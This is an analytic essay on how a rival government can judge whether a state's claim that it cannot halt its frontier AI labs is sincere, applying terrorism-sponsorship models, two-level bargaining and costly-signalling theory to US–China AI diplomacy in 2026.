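# How a rival can tell whether a government cannot stop its AI labs or only says so

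## The claim that a government cannot stop its AI labs

A plea of inability is a government's claim that it wants to stop some activity on its territory but lacks the legal or practical power to do so. States have long said this about armed groups, smugglers and hackers. They could also say it about the few companies building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other countries may come to see as a threat. A rival government has to decide whether to believe the plea. Threats will achieve little if the plea is true, because the threatened government cannot comply. But if it is false, responding with patience and offers of help gives the companies more time.

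The claim concerns frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American examples, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese ones. To train a model, a lab uses large numbers of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, which means the chips and the processing they provide.

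A halt here means a stop to the training of more capable models. A lab under a halt can still sell its existing models, whereas a lab that withdraws its chatbot can still train the successor, so a withdrawal does very little for a rival that fears next year's model. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training, through further tuning and through software that lets the model act as an agent, and that they cannot fully foresee the results. A halt would therefore slow the growth of capability but not stop it. The difference between a halt and a withdrawal also matters when a government claims it cannot stop its labs, because it might have the power to pull an unsafe product from sale but no power to forbid a training run.

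### Will and ability

The rival does not know whether the other government wants to halt its AI labs or whether it could, so the rival may be dealing with any of four kinds of government.

| | Able to halt its labs | Unable to halt its labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants a halt** | The labs stop. The rival has only to check that they really have. | The labs carry on. A plea of inability is true. |
| **Does not want a halt** | The labs carry on. A plea of inability is false. | The labs carry on. A plea is true about the power and false about the wish. |

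Only a government that is both willing and able to stop its AI labs produces a change that an outsider could observe, and even that takes some effort to detect because AI projects are hard to watch from abroad. The difficulty is telling a government that is willing but unable from one that could halt its labs, prefers not to, and claims it cannot. Their diplomats make the same statement and their labs carry on in the same way, but the sensible responses to them are close to opposite.

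A threat may work on a government that could stop its labs but won't. A bargain may work too, because the government can keep its side. A government that is willing but unable cannot stop them, whatever the incentive. A rival can help by supplying what that government lacks, or by waiting if a law is on its way through parliament and the labs are not moving too fast for that. Punishing such a government could make things worse by discrediting the officials who favour a halt. A government that is neither willing nor able is the hardest to deal with, because it would not use outside help, and a threat might change its mind without giving it the means to act. A rival would have to persuade it first and then equip it.

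A government's willingness to stop its labs is rarely a simple yes or no. It may be willing to halt only if its rivals halt too. Until they do, it counts as able but unwilling, and it is the best candidate for a bargain. It would do better to state that condition than to claim it cannot act. MIRI describes another case, in which a government may let private firms continue developing AI because it fears that any intervention would ruin its chance of winning the race. From abroad, that choice could easily be mistaken for inability.

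Ability comes in degrees too. A useful definition is that a government is unable to stop its labs when it cannot do so in the time that matters without breaking its own constitution. Almost any state could, in principle, send soldiers to its data centers and cut the power, so if that counted as ability, hardly any claim of inability would be true. Even under this definition, a government can be unable in several rather different ways.

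### Legal, practical and political inability

Legal inability means that the state has the police and engineers to stop a lab but lacks the legal authority. Either no statute allows an official to order a lab to stop training, or a court has issued an injunction suspending the order. The strength of this excuse depends on who could remove the obstacle. A government with a secure majority can pass the missing statute, so its excuse becomes less convincing as months pass. An injunction is a more convincing excuse, at least where judges are independent, because ministers cannot hurry them.

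Practical inability is the reverse case, in which the law permits a halt but the state cannot carry it out. The state may have no staff who can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, or the lab may have its people or chips in another country. Chinese companies' use of chips abroad already concerns the US government, which on 16 November 2026 announced restrictions meant to keep them from reaching advanced American chips through overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. When a company trains abroad, its home government can still give orders to its managers, and the host government can still give orders to the data center. Each government is therefore only partly unable to stop the training, and each can say that the other should act.

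Published model weights are another practical obstacle. Once a lab has released a model's weights for anyone to download, an order to the lab cannot recall the copies, and strangers can run the model and train it further. But this is a weaker excuse for failing to halt frontier development than it sounds, because the next, larger model still needs the lab's own compute, and a government that can reach that compute can stop it.

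Political inability means that the people who want a halt do not have the votes. In late November 2026 VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, had called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. If Congress voted down a bill to do this, its supporters could truthfully say that they had wanted a halt and could not get one. But a foreign government deals with the state as a whole, which would have decided against a halt.

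This kind of inability is the hardest to tell from unwillingness, so a rival has good reason to ask exactly who is unable. A president who campaigns for a halt and loses the vote is unable to impose one, at least until the next vote, but one who dislikes the idea and points to the legislature is unwilling. The three kinds of inability also differ in how an outsider can help. A rival could lend inspectors or share evidence with a government short of staff, but it cannot pass another country's statutes, and its open support might well sink a bill that was close to passing.

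### The threat of sabotage

The claim that a government cannot stop its AI labs has the highest stakes when a rival is considering sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers already face what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. On this argument, a rival loses either way, because everyone is in danger if the builders lose control of the system, and the builders gain overwhelming power over everyone else if they keep control. Rivals' options escalate from espionage to covert sabotage (an insider tampers with the weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training), then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies,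 and finally to physical strikes on data centers and broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centers that merely run consumer services, which is again roughly the line between inference and training. Other data centers could be attacked if even one rival believes a project there poses an unacceptable risk, whatever the home government says it wants. A false claim could be more useful here than anywhere else, because a rival that believes it may hold back while the labs finish their work. If the claim is true but the rival disbelieves it, the rival could attack a country whose government would have liked to stop the project itself.

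How much it matters whether a government really cannot stop its labs depends on how the rival's threat is supposed to work. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave the state worse off even if the project succeeds. Denial does not depend on the home government's cooperation, because a sabotaged training run fails whether or not ministers approved of it. Punishment works only if the government can respond to it. MIRI doubts that denial would be enough, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version when something goes wrong, so sabotage would only delay them. It concludes that the threat would probably have to rely on punishment. If MIRI is right, real inability is a serious weakness in the scheme, since punishment would hurt people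 who cannot end the project. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that sabotage is fairly easy, it matters less to a rival whether the government is telling the truth.

### What Washington and Beijing had said by November 2026

So far the two governments that matter most have talked about what they want and hardly at all about what they are able to do. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, for superintelligence, is his name for AI in general. He added that the United States would not allow it. He also conceded that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, which leaves room for some safety rules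 but hardly for a halt.

His line in September had been no softer. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they advance their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said that they agreed. Trump's answer, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* tells it, was to telephone the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declare the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and insist that the country must beat China. This is a government that does not want a halt and says so. It would also have had trouble presenting itself as the helpless party that week, with the heads of three of its frontier labs asking in public for a slower pace. (They asked for a slowdown, which is less than a halt, and asking cost them little.)

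Chinese leaders have sounded different. On the day of Trump's speech, Xi Jinping told him that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had made the same point at the White House on 24 September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Xi's words do not show that he would stop the labs, because keeping AI under human control concerns how systems behave and who commands them, and a state can pursue that aim while its labs train ever larger models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding.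 It concerns how AI is used, so labs could keep training larger models under it too.

Chinese officials have been cool and a little evasive about a slowdown itself. When reporters asked about the American lab heads' proposal on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow its own labs. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, so the rebuke may have been aimed at that as much as at the slowdown. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports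 that Guo said the next day that China puts equal emphasis on development and security and wants stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", but that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own. That last remark is compatible with a willingness to act if others act too, but it is far from an offer to do so.

The closest thing to a claim of inability is a secondhand account of a statement by the Chinese foreign ministry. RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, which relays a report by NBC News, says the ministry called the development of AI a general trend that nobody can stop and urged countries to cooperate on the risks instead of holding the technology back. That statement concerns the technology as a whole, and a government could believe it and still be able to halt the labs inside its own borders.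 Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Bloomberg, describes a state that keeps strict control over its technology sector at home and is not inclined to accept outside limits on development. By that description, China is able to stop its labs but unwilling to do so. However, the controls that the article mentions cover public content and the security of systems, and power over those does not prove that Beijing could detect and stop a large training run.

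Neither government has claimed in these statements that it cannot stop its AI labs, and there seems to be no public case so far of any government doing so. This finding is tentative, since such a claim could easily sit in a diplomatic note or a parliamentary answer that drew no press. With no known claim to examine, the question is what would count as evidence if a government made one.

A government may soon have occasion to claim that it cannot stop its AI labs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after the September summit the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Through such a channel, one government might learn that something had gone badly wrong at a lab in the other country, ask why the authorities there did not shut the work down, and be told that they could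 not. By late November the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but The Straits Times described its scope and operation as still unclear.

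## Why a government might pretend to be unable

A rival has good reason to treat a government that cannot stop its AI labs more leniently than one that will not. But once unwilling governments know that the rival does this, they can get the same leniency by claiming to be unable. Political scientists have worked out this logic in disputes over armed groups.

### Sponsors that pose as hosts

In research on terrorism, a sponsor is a state that supports a group and wants it to succeed. A host is a state whose territory a group uses against the government's wishes. The usual advice is to impose sanctions on sponsors and trade with hosts, because lost revenue leaves a sponsor with less to spend on the group but a host with less to spend on police. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model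 of what happens when outsiders cannot be sure which kind of state they face.

The model has three players: a government under attack, the group, and the foreign state where the group is based. The foreign state knows whether it is a sponsor or a host, while the government has only an estimate. A sponsor decides whether the group attacks, and loses an amount, k, by supporting it. In a host state, the group decides for itself. The government sees the attack but not who ordered it, and then chooses whether to impose sanctions.

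Let p be the group's chance of getting its way when no state helps or hinders it, and let b be the foreign state's capacity, which runs from 1 (very weak) to 2 (very strong). A sponsor multiplies the group's chance by b, and a host divides it by b. Sanctions therefore have opposite effects in the two cases. In the numbers below, p is 0.3, a value Bapat and colleagues use to illustrate the model, and b is 1.4, a middling capacity.

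| Group's chance of success | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state is a sponsor | bp = 0.42 | (b − 1)p = 0.12 |
| Foreign state is a host | p/b = 0.21 | p/(b − 1) = 0.75 |

Sanctions on a sponsor always cut the group's chance by p. They also cost the government bφ in lost trade, where b is the sponsor's capacity and φ is the size of the economic relationship, because trade with a more capable state is worth more. Punishing a known sponsor therefore makes sense only if p is greater than bφ, and sponsorship makes sense only if bp is greater than its cost, k. With the illustrative values φ = 0.18 and k = 0.35, states with a capacity below about 1.17 do not find sponsorship worthwhile, and states above about 1.67 are too valuable to punish. The government therefore believes a very weak state that claims to be a host. It does not believe a very strong state, because a strong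 host would have deterred the group, but it tolerates the sponsorship to keep the trade.

A sponsor benefits from pretending in the middle range, where the government cannot tell sponsors from hosts and wrongly punishing a host does enormous damage (the group's chance jumps from 0.21 to 0.75). With these numbers, the article's formula implies that the government should be about 94% sure it faces a sponsor before it imposes sanctions, so a sponsor posing as a host can escape them even when the government strongly suspects it. Even a government that starts out more than 94% sure cannot punish every attack. If it did, sponsors would stop attacking, any remaining attacks would come from hosts, and the sanctions would be a mistake. Its best course is to sanction some attacks, unpredictably. In this example, a rate of about 15% is enough to leave a sponsor no better off for attacking.

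Pakistan is the article's main example. After the attacks of September 2001, its leader, Pervez Musharraf, pledged to help the United States against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and the United States gave Pakistan billions in aid. The Taliban regrouped in 2004 anyway and began attacking from Pakistan's tribal areas. Thousands of Pakistani soldiers died fighting them and Musharraf faced several assassination attempts, as one would expect of a host. But leaked reports indicate that Pakistan acted more like a sponsor, often warning al-Qaeda operatives of coming drone strikes.

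Bapat and colleagues could not test for pretence directly, so they tested whether sanctions fall mostly on states of middling capacity. Their data cover 3,725 country-years from 85 countries where terrorists attacked American interests between 1970 and 2005. The United States imposed sanctions 164 times in those country-years. They measured capacity in four ways, including income per head and the state's reach into its citizens' lives. With each measure, the likelihood of sanctions rose and then fell as capacity increased, although one set of estimates was imprecise for the most capable states. The number of attacks made no significant difference to the likelihood of sanctions.

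This fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which no government is pretending. Washington may spare weak states because sanctions would destabilise them, and strong states because sanctions would be expensive. The data include sanctions that Washington imposed for other stated reasons, such as drug trafficking. Bapat and colleagues also left out the Group of Eight, NATO allies and other major powers, the states most likely to have a frontier lab.

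The model applies to AI if a frontier lab takes the place of the armed group and continued training takes the place of the attack. The sponsor is then a government that pretends it cannot stop the lab, and the host is one that wants to stop it but cannot. A foreign rival sees the training go on, cannot see whether the home government wanted it to, and chooses between punishment and help. Governments still have an incentive to pose as unable, but the rival has more trouble inferring the truth from a state's capacity. In the model, everyone can see how capable the state is, and only its wishes are secret. But a government that says it cannot stop a lab is making a claim about its capacity, and a rich state with excellent police may still have no law that lets it stop a training run.

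The stakes change the result too. Very strong states need no disguise in the model, because trade protects them. If a rival came to see a foreign lab as a threat to its survival, lost trade would weigh little beside the danger, and even the strongest state would have a reason to plead inability. On the other hand, some kinds of pressure on AI are less harmful when they hit the wrong target. Sanctions on a host help the armed group, whereas a ban on chip sales slows a lab whether its government is sincere or not, so a rival that relies on such a ban can afford to be less certain. (The same is hardly true of an air strike.)

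### Aid that lasts as long as the problem

A government can also start out sincere and lose its reasons to hurry. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) models the United States giving military aid to states with terrorism problems and withdrawing it when the terrorist campaign ends. The host state can work to defeat the groups, negotiate with them or let the conflict drag on, and outsiders find it hard to judge how much effort it is making. Because victory would end the aid, the host has little incentive to win quickly. Economists call this moral hazard, where protecting someone from a problem weakens their reason to prevent it.

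In this model, aid does help keep the groups out of power, because it gives the host a reason not to settle with them. Bapat reported that data on terrorism from 1997 to 2006 supported the model's predictions. *Negative Returns*, a later working paper from the Hoover Institution, covers 106 countries between 1986 and 2011. It links greater American military aid to more anti-American terrorism and finds no improvement in the recipients' state capacity. But worsening terrorism may also attract more aid, which is hard to rule out completely with data of this kind.

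Security aid sometimes works. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) contrasts two countries where the United States helped create new counterterrorism forces after attacks on Western targets. Indonesia's democratic government then almost eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism, while in Yemen al-Qaeda's local branch held nearly all of the southern half of the country by 2015.

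Suppose a government says it cannot stop its AI labs, and a rival responds by paying for inspectors and suspending tariffs until the government gains the power to halt them. The government would lose the tariff relief as soon as it gained that power, so even a sincere government might be in no hurry to gain it. The rival could avoid this by starting the largest benefits when the labs halt and continuing them only while the halt lasts. An offer of help can also test sincerity, because a government that is pretending has no use for the power it says it lacks.

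The parallel is weaker for the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Neither depends on foreign aid, and anything a rival offered would probably be small compared with what the labs bring in. A donor also loses when a host government settles with terrorists, but a government's settlement with its labs might include slower AI development, which a rival would be foolish to pay to prevent.

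### When a reputation for control is a liability

Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, asked why extremist attacks wreck some peace processes and not others. In their model, moderates negotiate with an opponent that cannot be sure they mean to keep the peace. Extremists choose whether to attack the opponent, which then decides whether to go on with the agreement. Attacks are most likely to end the agreement when the opponent's public thinks the moderates are strong. Kydd and Walter applied the model to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

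In an invented example, the public thinks there is a 50% chance that the moderates are sincere. Strong moderates would stop 90% of attacks if they were sincere and 20% if they were not, so one successful attack should lower the public's estimate of their sincerity from 50% to 11%. Weak moderates might stop only 30% of attacks if they were sincere and 20% if they were not. The same attack then lowers the estimate only to 47%, because it would probably have succeeded even if they were sincere.

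Suppose two governments agreed to halt their AI labs, and a lab in one country secretly continued. Its discovery would damage trust most if that country's government had a reputation for control. Beijing would struggle to persuade Washington that a Chinese lab had acted alone, because outsiders believe it controls its technology companies strictly. An American president could point to the limits that the courts and Congress place on presidential power. A government that expects breaches, or plans to permit them, therefore has a motive to seem unable to control its labs beforehand.

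A lab that breaks a halt wants a better model and tries to keep the breach secret, unlike extremists, who attack publicly in order to break the agreement. The rival may therefore hear of the lab's breach late, from its own spies, and wonder why the home government did not report it first. A sincere government has no such chance to come forward about a terrorist attack, because the attack is already public.

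### How labs differ from armed groups

In all the terrorism models, a sincere government simply wants to be rid of the group. AI labs, however, are lawful businesses that pay taxes and often sell to the state, and their work may give the government a military or economic lead. In the model of sponsors and hosts, weak states do not sponsor groups because the cost, k, outweighs what they would gain, bp. For a government that likes what its labs are doing, k is zero or negative, since letting them carry on brings in money. Then bp is always greater than k, and there is no longer a range in which the rival can safely believe a weak state.

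The same benefits make it harder to say what counts as a sincere government. A cabinet may honestly fear what its labs are building and still depend on them for defence software and tax revenue. Such a government falls between a host and a sponsor, and its claim that it cannot stop its labs may be partly true, a possibility the models leave out.

Inaction also reveals less about a government's intentions when it involves labs rather than militants. Police who leave known militants alone are failing to enforce their own law, and outsiders can fairly ask why, whereas officials who leave a lab alone may be obeying the law. But a government would find it harder to claim credibly that it cannot find or reach labs, because they have registered offices, named directors and large electricity bills.

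### Breaking a promise and failing to deliver one

A government can claim inability before an agreement, as a reason not to sign, or afterwards, as an excuse for breaking it. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described a leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreigners and the other with the domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the deal needs. Voluntary defection is when a government breaks a promise because it benefits from breaking it. Involuntary defection is when it fails to keep a promise because the people at home will not ratify it, as when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Putnam noted that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish, and that a calculating negotiator may present voluntary defection as involuntary.

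Weakness at home also helps a government bargain. Putnam calls the agreements that could win approval at home a government's win-set. A negotiator with a small win-set can refuse concessions by saying they would never pass. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept it. In talks on AI, a government might say that its legislature would accept safety tests but never a halt, and so get the weaker agreement it preferred all along. The tactic can backfire, because if the two sides' win-sets become too small to overlap, they will reach no agreement.

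Pleading inability can also do lasting damage to a government's credibility. A partner who believes the plea will have less trust in the government's next promise, on this subject and perhaps on others. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, American officials worked hard to show both that President Carter faced severe limits at home on energy policy and that he could deliver what he did promise. A government that wanted anything else from its rival would hesitate to say that it had no control over its most important companies.

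The Bonn summit also shows that a government may not have a single set of wishes. In Germany, Japan and the United States, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant while privately favouring the economic stimulus that he "let himself" be pushed into. Putnam argues that foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without allies inside these governments. Officials who favour a halt may therefore be telling the truth when they say they cannot impose one, until a foreign demand gives them the support they need.

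### Chosen incapacity

A government may lack the power to stop its AI labs because it chose not to create that power. It might vote down a bill that would let officials stop a training run, then tell a rival a year later that no official has the authority. Thomas Schelling, quoted by Putnam, observed that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". A government that understood this might deliberately leave its officials without the authority to intervene.

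A government that has refused to create the legal power to stop its AI labs may say that it wants a halt but cannot impose one. Whether it really is unable depends on how long creating that power would take. If it could pass a law in nine months and a training run is a year away, it is able to stop the run, and its plea is false even if it describes current law accurately. If the run is three months away, the government cannot lawfully stop it, and its earlier refusal is a reason to blame it but not a reason to expect a threat to work. In both cases, the refusal is evidence against its claim that it wants a halt.

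A rival can also consider whether the leader claiming inability chose to lack the power. President Trump has declared his opposition to anything that would control or stifle superintelligence, so if his administration later said it had no legal power to halt the labs, a rival could reasonably answer that it had never wanted any. A successor who campaigned for a halt and found no law that allowed one would deserve more patience, at least for the months it takes to pass a bill. A leader blocked at home might also look for a way around the obstacle. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (Simmons, 2002) identified political incapacity at home as one reason governments hand territorial disputes to international bodies.

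*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) distinguishes making rules from making them work. It suggests that a state can perhaps fairly be held to account for failing to take the formal legislative steps that a treaty requires. Building an effective regulator, however, takes expertise, staff and money, and a state can fail at that in good faith. By this standard, a government that has a law against dangerous training runs but too few engineers to enforce it has a better excuse than one with no such law. If a rival accepts both excuses equally, every government has a reason to put off legislating.

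### Lack of capacity or lack of will

Pretence may be less common than all this suggests. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties in deliberate defiance, and that the usual causes are ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that large changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty is meant to change private behaviour. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their consumption of the chemicals concerned. An expert group concluded that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Even capable states sometimes fail to control private companies. Iraq's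 nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably as high as anywhere.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify how often states comply with treaties in general, and they treat it as a working assumption that states tend to comply. Their article also describes a clear case of bad faith. The Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States required such radars to be at the edge of the country. Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach.

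Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may show only that states sign easy treaties. They compare it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it switches from Mahler to Haydn. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. In their example of two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side punishes cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures come from assumed values rather than real trade, but the reasoning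 is general.

A halt on frontier training would be a very deep agreement, because it would ask governments to give up something that they and their companies badly want. The good record of shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that a government which failed to deliver a halt was unable to. The point about private behaviour does apply, since a halt would bind companies, but less strongly than it does to sulphur. A government can plausibly fail to regulate millions of drivers because it lacks staff, whereas stopping a handful of labs takes a law and some competent engineers. If the government is rich and has had a few years' warning, lack of capacity is harder to accept as an explanation.

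## When a costly action separates sincere from pretending governments

A government that claims it cannot stop its AI labs can back the claim with action, such as passing a law, fining a lab or giving up some chips. The rival then has to judge whether a pretending government would have done the same. If a pretender would lose too much by copying the action, it is a costly signal, and the rival learns something from it. A speech is cheap talk because a government gives up almost nothing by making it, whether it is true or false.

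A little algebra shows which actions qualify. Let V be what a government gains if the rival believes it, such as relief from sanctions. Let c be what the action costs any government, in money or political trouble. Let L be a further loss that only a pretending government feels, because the action takes away AI progress that it secretly wanted to keep. A sincere government wants that progress to stop, so it does not count it as a loss. It will act if V is greater than c, while a pretender will act only if V is greater than c + L. The action therefore separates the two when

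c < V < c + L.

The table works this out for two actions, with illustrative numbers and V set at 100.

| Action | c | L | Sincere government's net gain | Pretender's net gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a law that nobody enforces | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95 | Both |
| Taking a step that slows the labs | 40 | 150 | 60 | −90 | Only the sincere government |

An action's expense does not by itself show that a government is sincere. If an AI safety ministry costs 90 and never interferes with a lab, sincere and pretending governments both still come out 10 ahead by building one, so both will. An action with a c of 1 and an L of 120 would cost a sincere government almost nothing and would still deter a pretender. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives the general rule that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything.

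In practice, the action usually harms a sincere government too. Yoder compares threats, which are meant to make a state look determined, with reassurance, which is meant to make it look harmless. He argues that reassurance is harder because the best-known signals of good intentions leave even a well-meaning state more exposed. A government that says it cannot stop its labs is offering a form of reassurance, since it claims to share the rival's wish for a halt. If it slows its labs while the rival's labs carry on, it may fall behind, and c should include that risk. If a sincere government also valued the taxes and defence software from its labs at 75, it would lose 115 in total by slowing them, more than the 100 it gains by being believed, so it would not act either. Inaction is therefore weak evidence of pretence when the action would hurt almost any government.

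The condition also assumes that a pretender that refuses to act keeps its AI progress and faces only tariffs or similar penalties. Suppose instead that the rival would respond by sabotaging the labs, destroying progress worth 120 of the 150. The pretender would then lose only 30 more in progress by acting than by refusing. Its total loss from acting falls to 70, so it copies the sincere government. The action no longer works as a test, though the rival may not mind much, because the pretender has to slow its labs to pass.

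### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by accepting a loss immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if they go back on their word. That loss is usually public anger at home, which Fearon calls audience costs. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of gaining credibility by tying one's own hands to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

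Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds of cost differ both in when the government incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost, and Quek named and studied the other two, installment costs and reducible costs. The examples in the table apply the scheme to a halt.

| | The bill is the same whatever the government does later | The bill depends on what the government does later |
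|---|---|---|
| **The government pays now** | Sunk cost: it builds a centre for testing AI models | Reducible cost: it leaves a deposit abroad and gets it back if it keeps its word |
| **The government pays later** | Installment cost: it funds a team of inspectors every year | Tied hands: it promises voters to do something and faces their anger if it does not |

Real actions tend to combine different types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an ally's country, where the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. Unlike sunk costs, installment costs lie in the future, and a government can stop paying them. A legislature that funds AI inspectors this year may cut their funding next year, so the rival has to discount promised spending.

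CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted possible AI policies into the same four categories. For example, it lists licensing requirements as a sunk cost and tools that account for the use of chips in data centers as an installment cost. When a government claims it cannot stop its labs, a policy's category matters less than its effect on the labs. A licensing office that approves every application costs money to run but takes nothing from a pretender, so its L is zero. L becomes large once the office starts refusing licences for big training runs.

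Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats of war, and a country that threatens war can decide whether to fight. A government that truly cannot stop its labs does not have that choice. Suppose it leaves a deposit of 200 abroad and agrees to lose the money if any lab trains a larger model. A sincere government would probably lose it, while a pretender could get it back whenever it liked by ordering the halt it claims it cannot order. Making the penalty depend on the outcome therefore favours the pretender. The penalty has to depend on something a willing government can do even if it fails to stop the labs, such as putting a bill before parliament by a certain date or refusing permits that it has the power to refuse.

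Reducible costs can work without a deposit. Quek describes how a government that builds bomb shelters pays at once but would suffer less if war came, which makes its threat to fight more believable even though shelters do little to win battles. A government could similarly prepare for a halt in AI development by finding other suppliers for the defence software it buys from its frontier labs, or by helping regions that depend on data centers attract other work. It would recover much of that expense if the labs stopped and very little if they carried on. A government that truly cannot stop its labs could send this signal, because the preparations require no power over them. But a rich pretender could afford the same preparations, and they don't slow the labs, so they are supporting evidence at best.

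Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults recruited online read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average answers, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

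| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost (sunk, tied-hands and installment), a low cost raised credibility no more than no cost. One possible reason, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs raised credibility, but high installment costs raised it too little over a costless threat to be statistically reliable. Only reducible costs improved credibility at both the low and high levels. The rows are best read separately, because the "no cost" answers range from 3.11 to 4.45 even though the cost was zero in every case, which suggests that the wording of each scenario also affected the answers.

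The experiments measure what people believe, not what they should believe. They also concern threats, and their subjects were ordinary citizens rather than intelligence analysts, though an earlier study that Quek cites found that a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. Still, a government that tries to win over a rival with a token fine might gain nothing, or even draw attention to how little it was ready to do.

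### When the prize is decisive power

The four kinds of cost differ in how well they work as signals when the stakes are very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to dominate any rival, and rivals might start a war to prevent it. The paper examines whether Washington could convince them that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. That promise differs from a plea of inability, in which a government says it would rather its labs did not build the AI at all. The analysis is still useful here because a pretending government may be hoping to gain the same dominance.

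The model has a restrained type of government, which gains nothing from domination, and an aggressive type, which gains a great deal. The government sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the government gets its AI and chooses whether to dominate. Sunk costs fail to separate the two types. Suppose a war would cost each side 50 and domination is worth 200 to the aggressive type. A restrained government would sink up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would sink up to 250, because it would avoid the war and also gain 200 from domination. The aggressive government would therefore match any sum the restrained one is willing to sink. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the government bears them whether or not it dominates.

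In the separating condition, V is larger for the dishonest government and L is zero. The same would be true of a government that falsely claimed it could not stop its labs, expected them to give it decisive power, and responded to its rival's doubts by funding testing centres and conferences.

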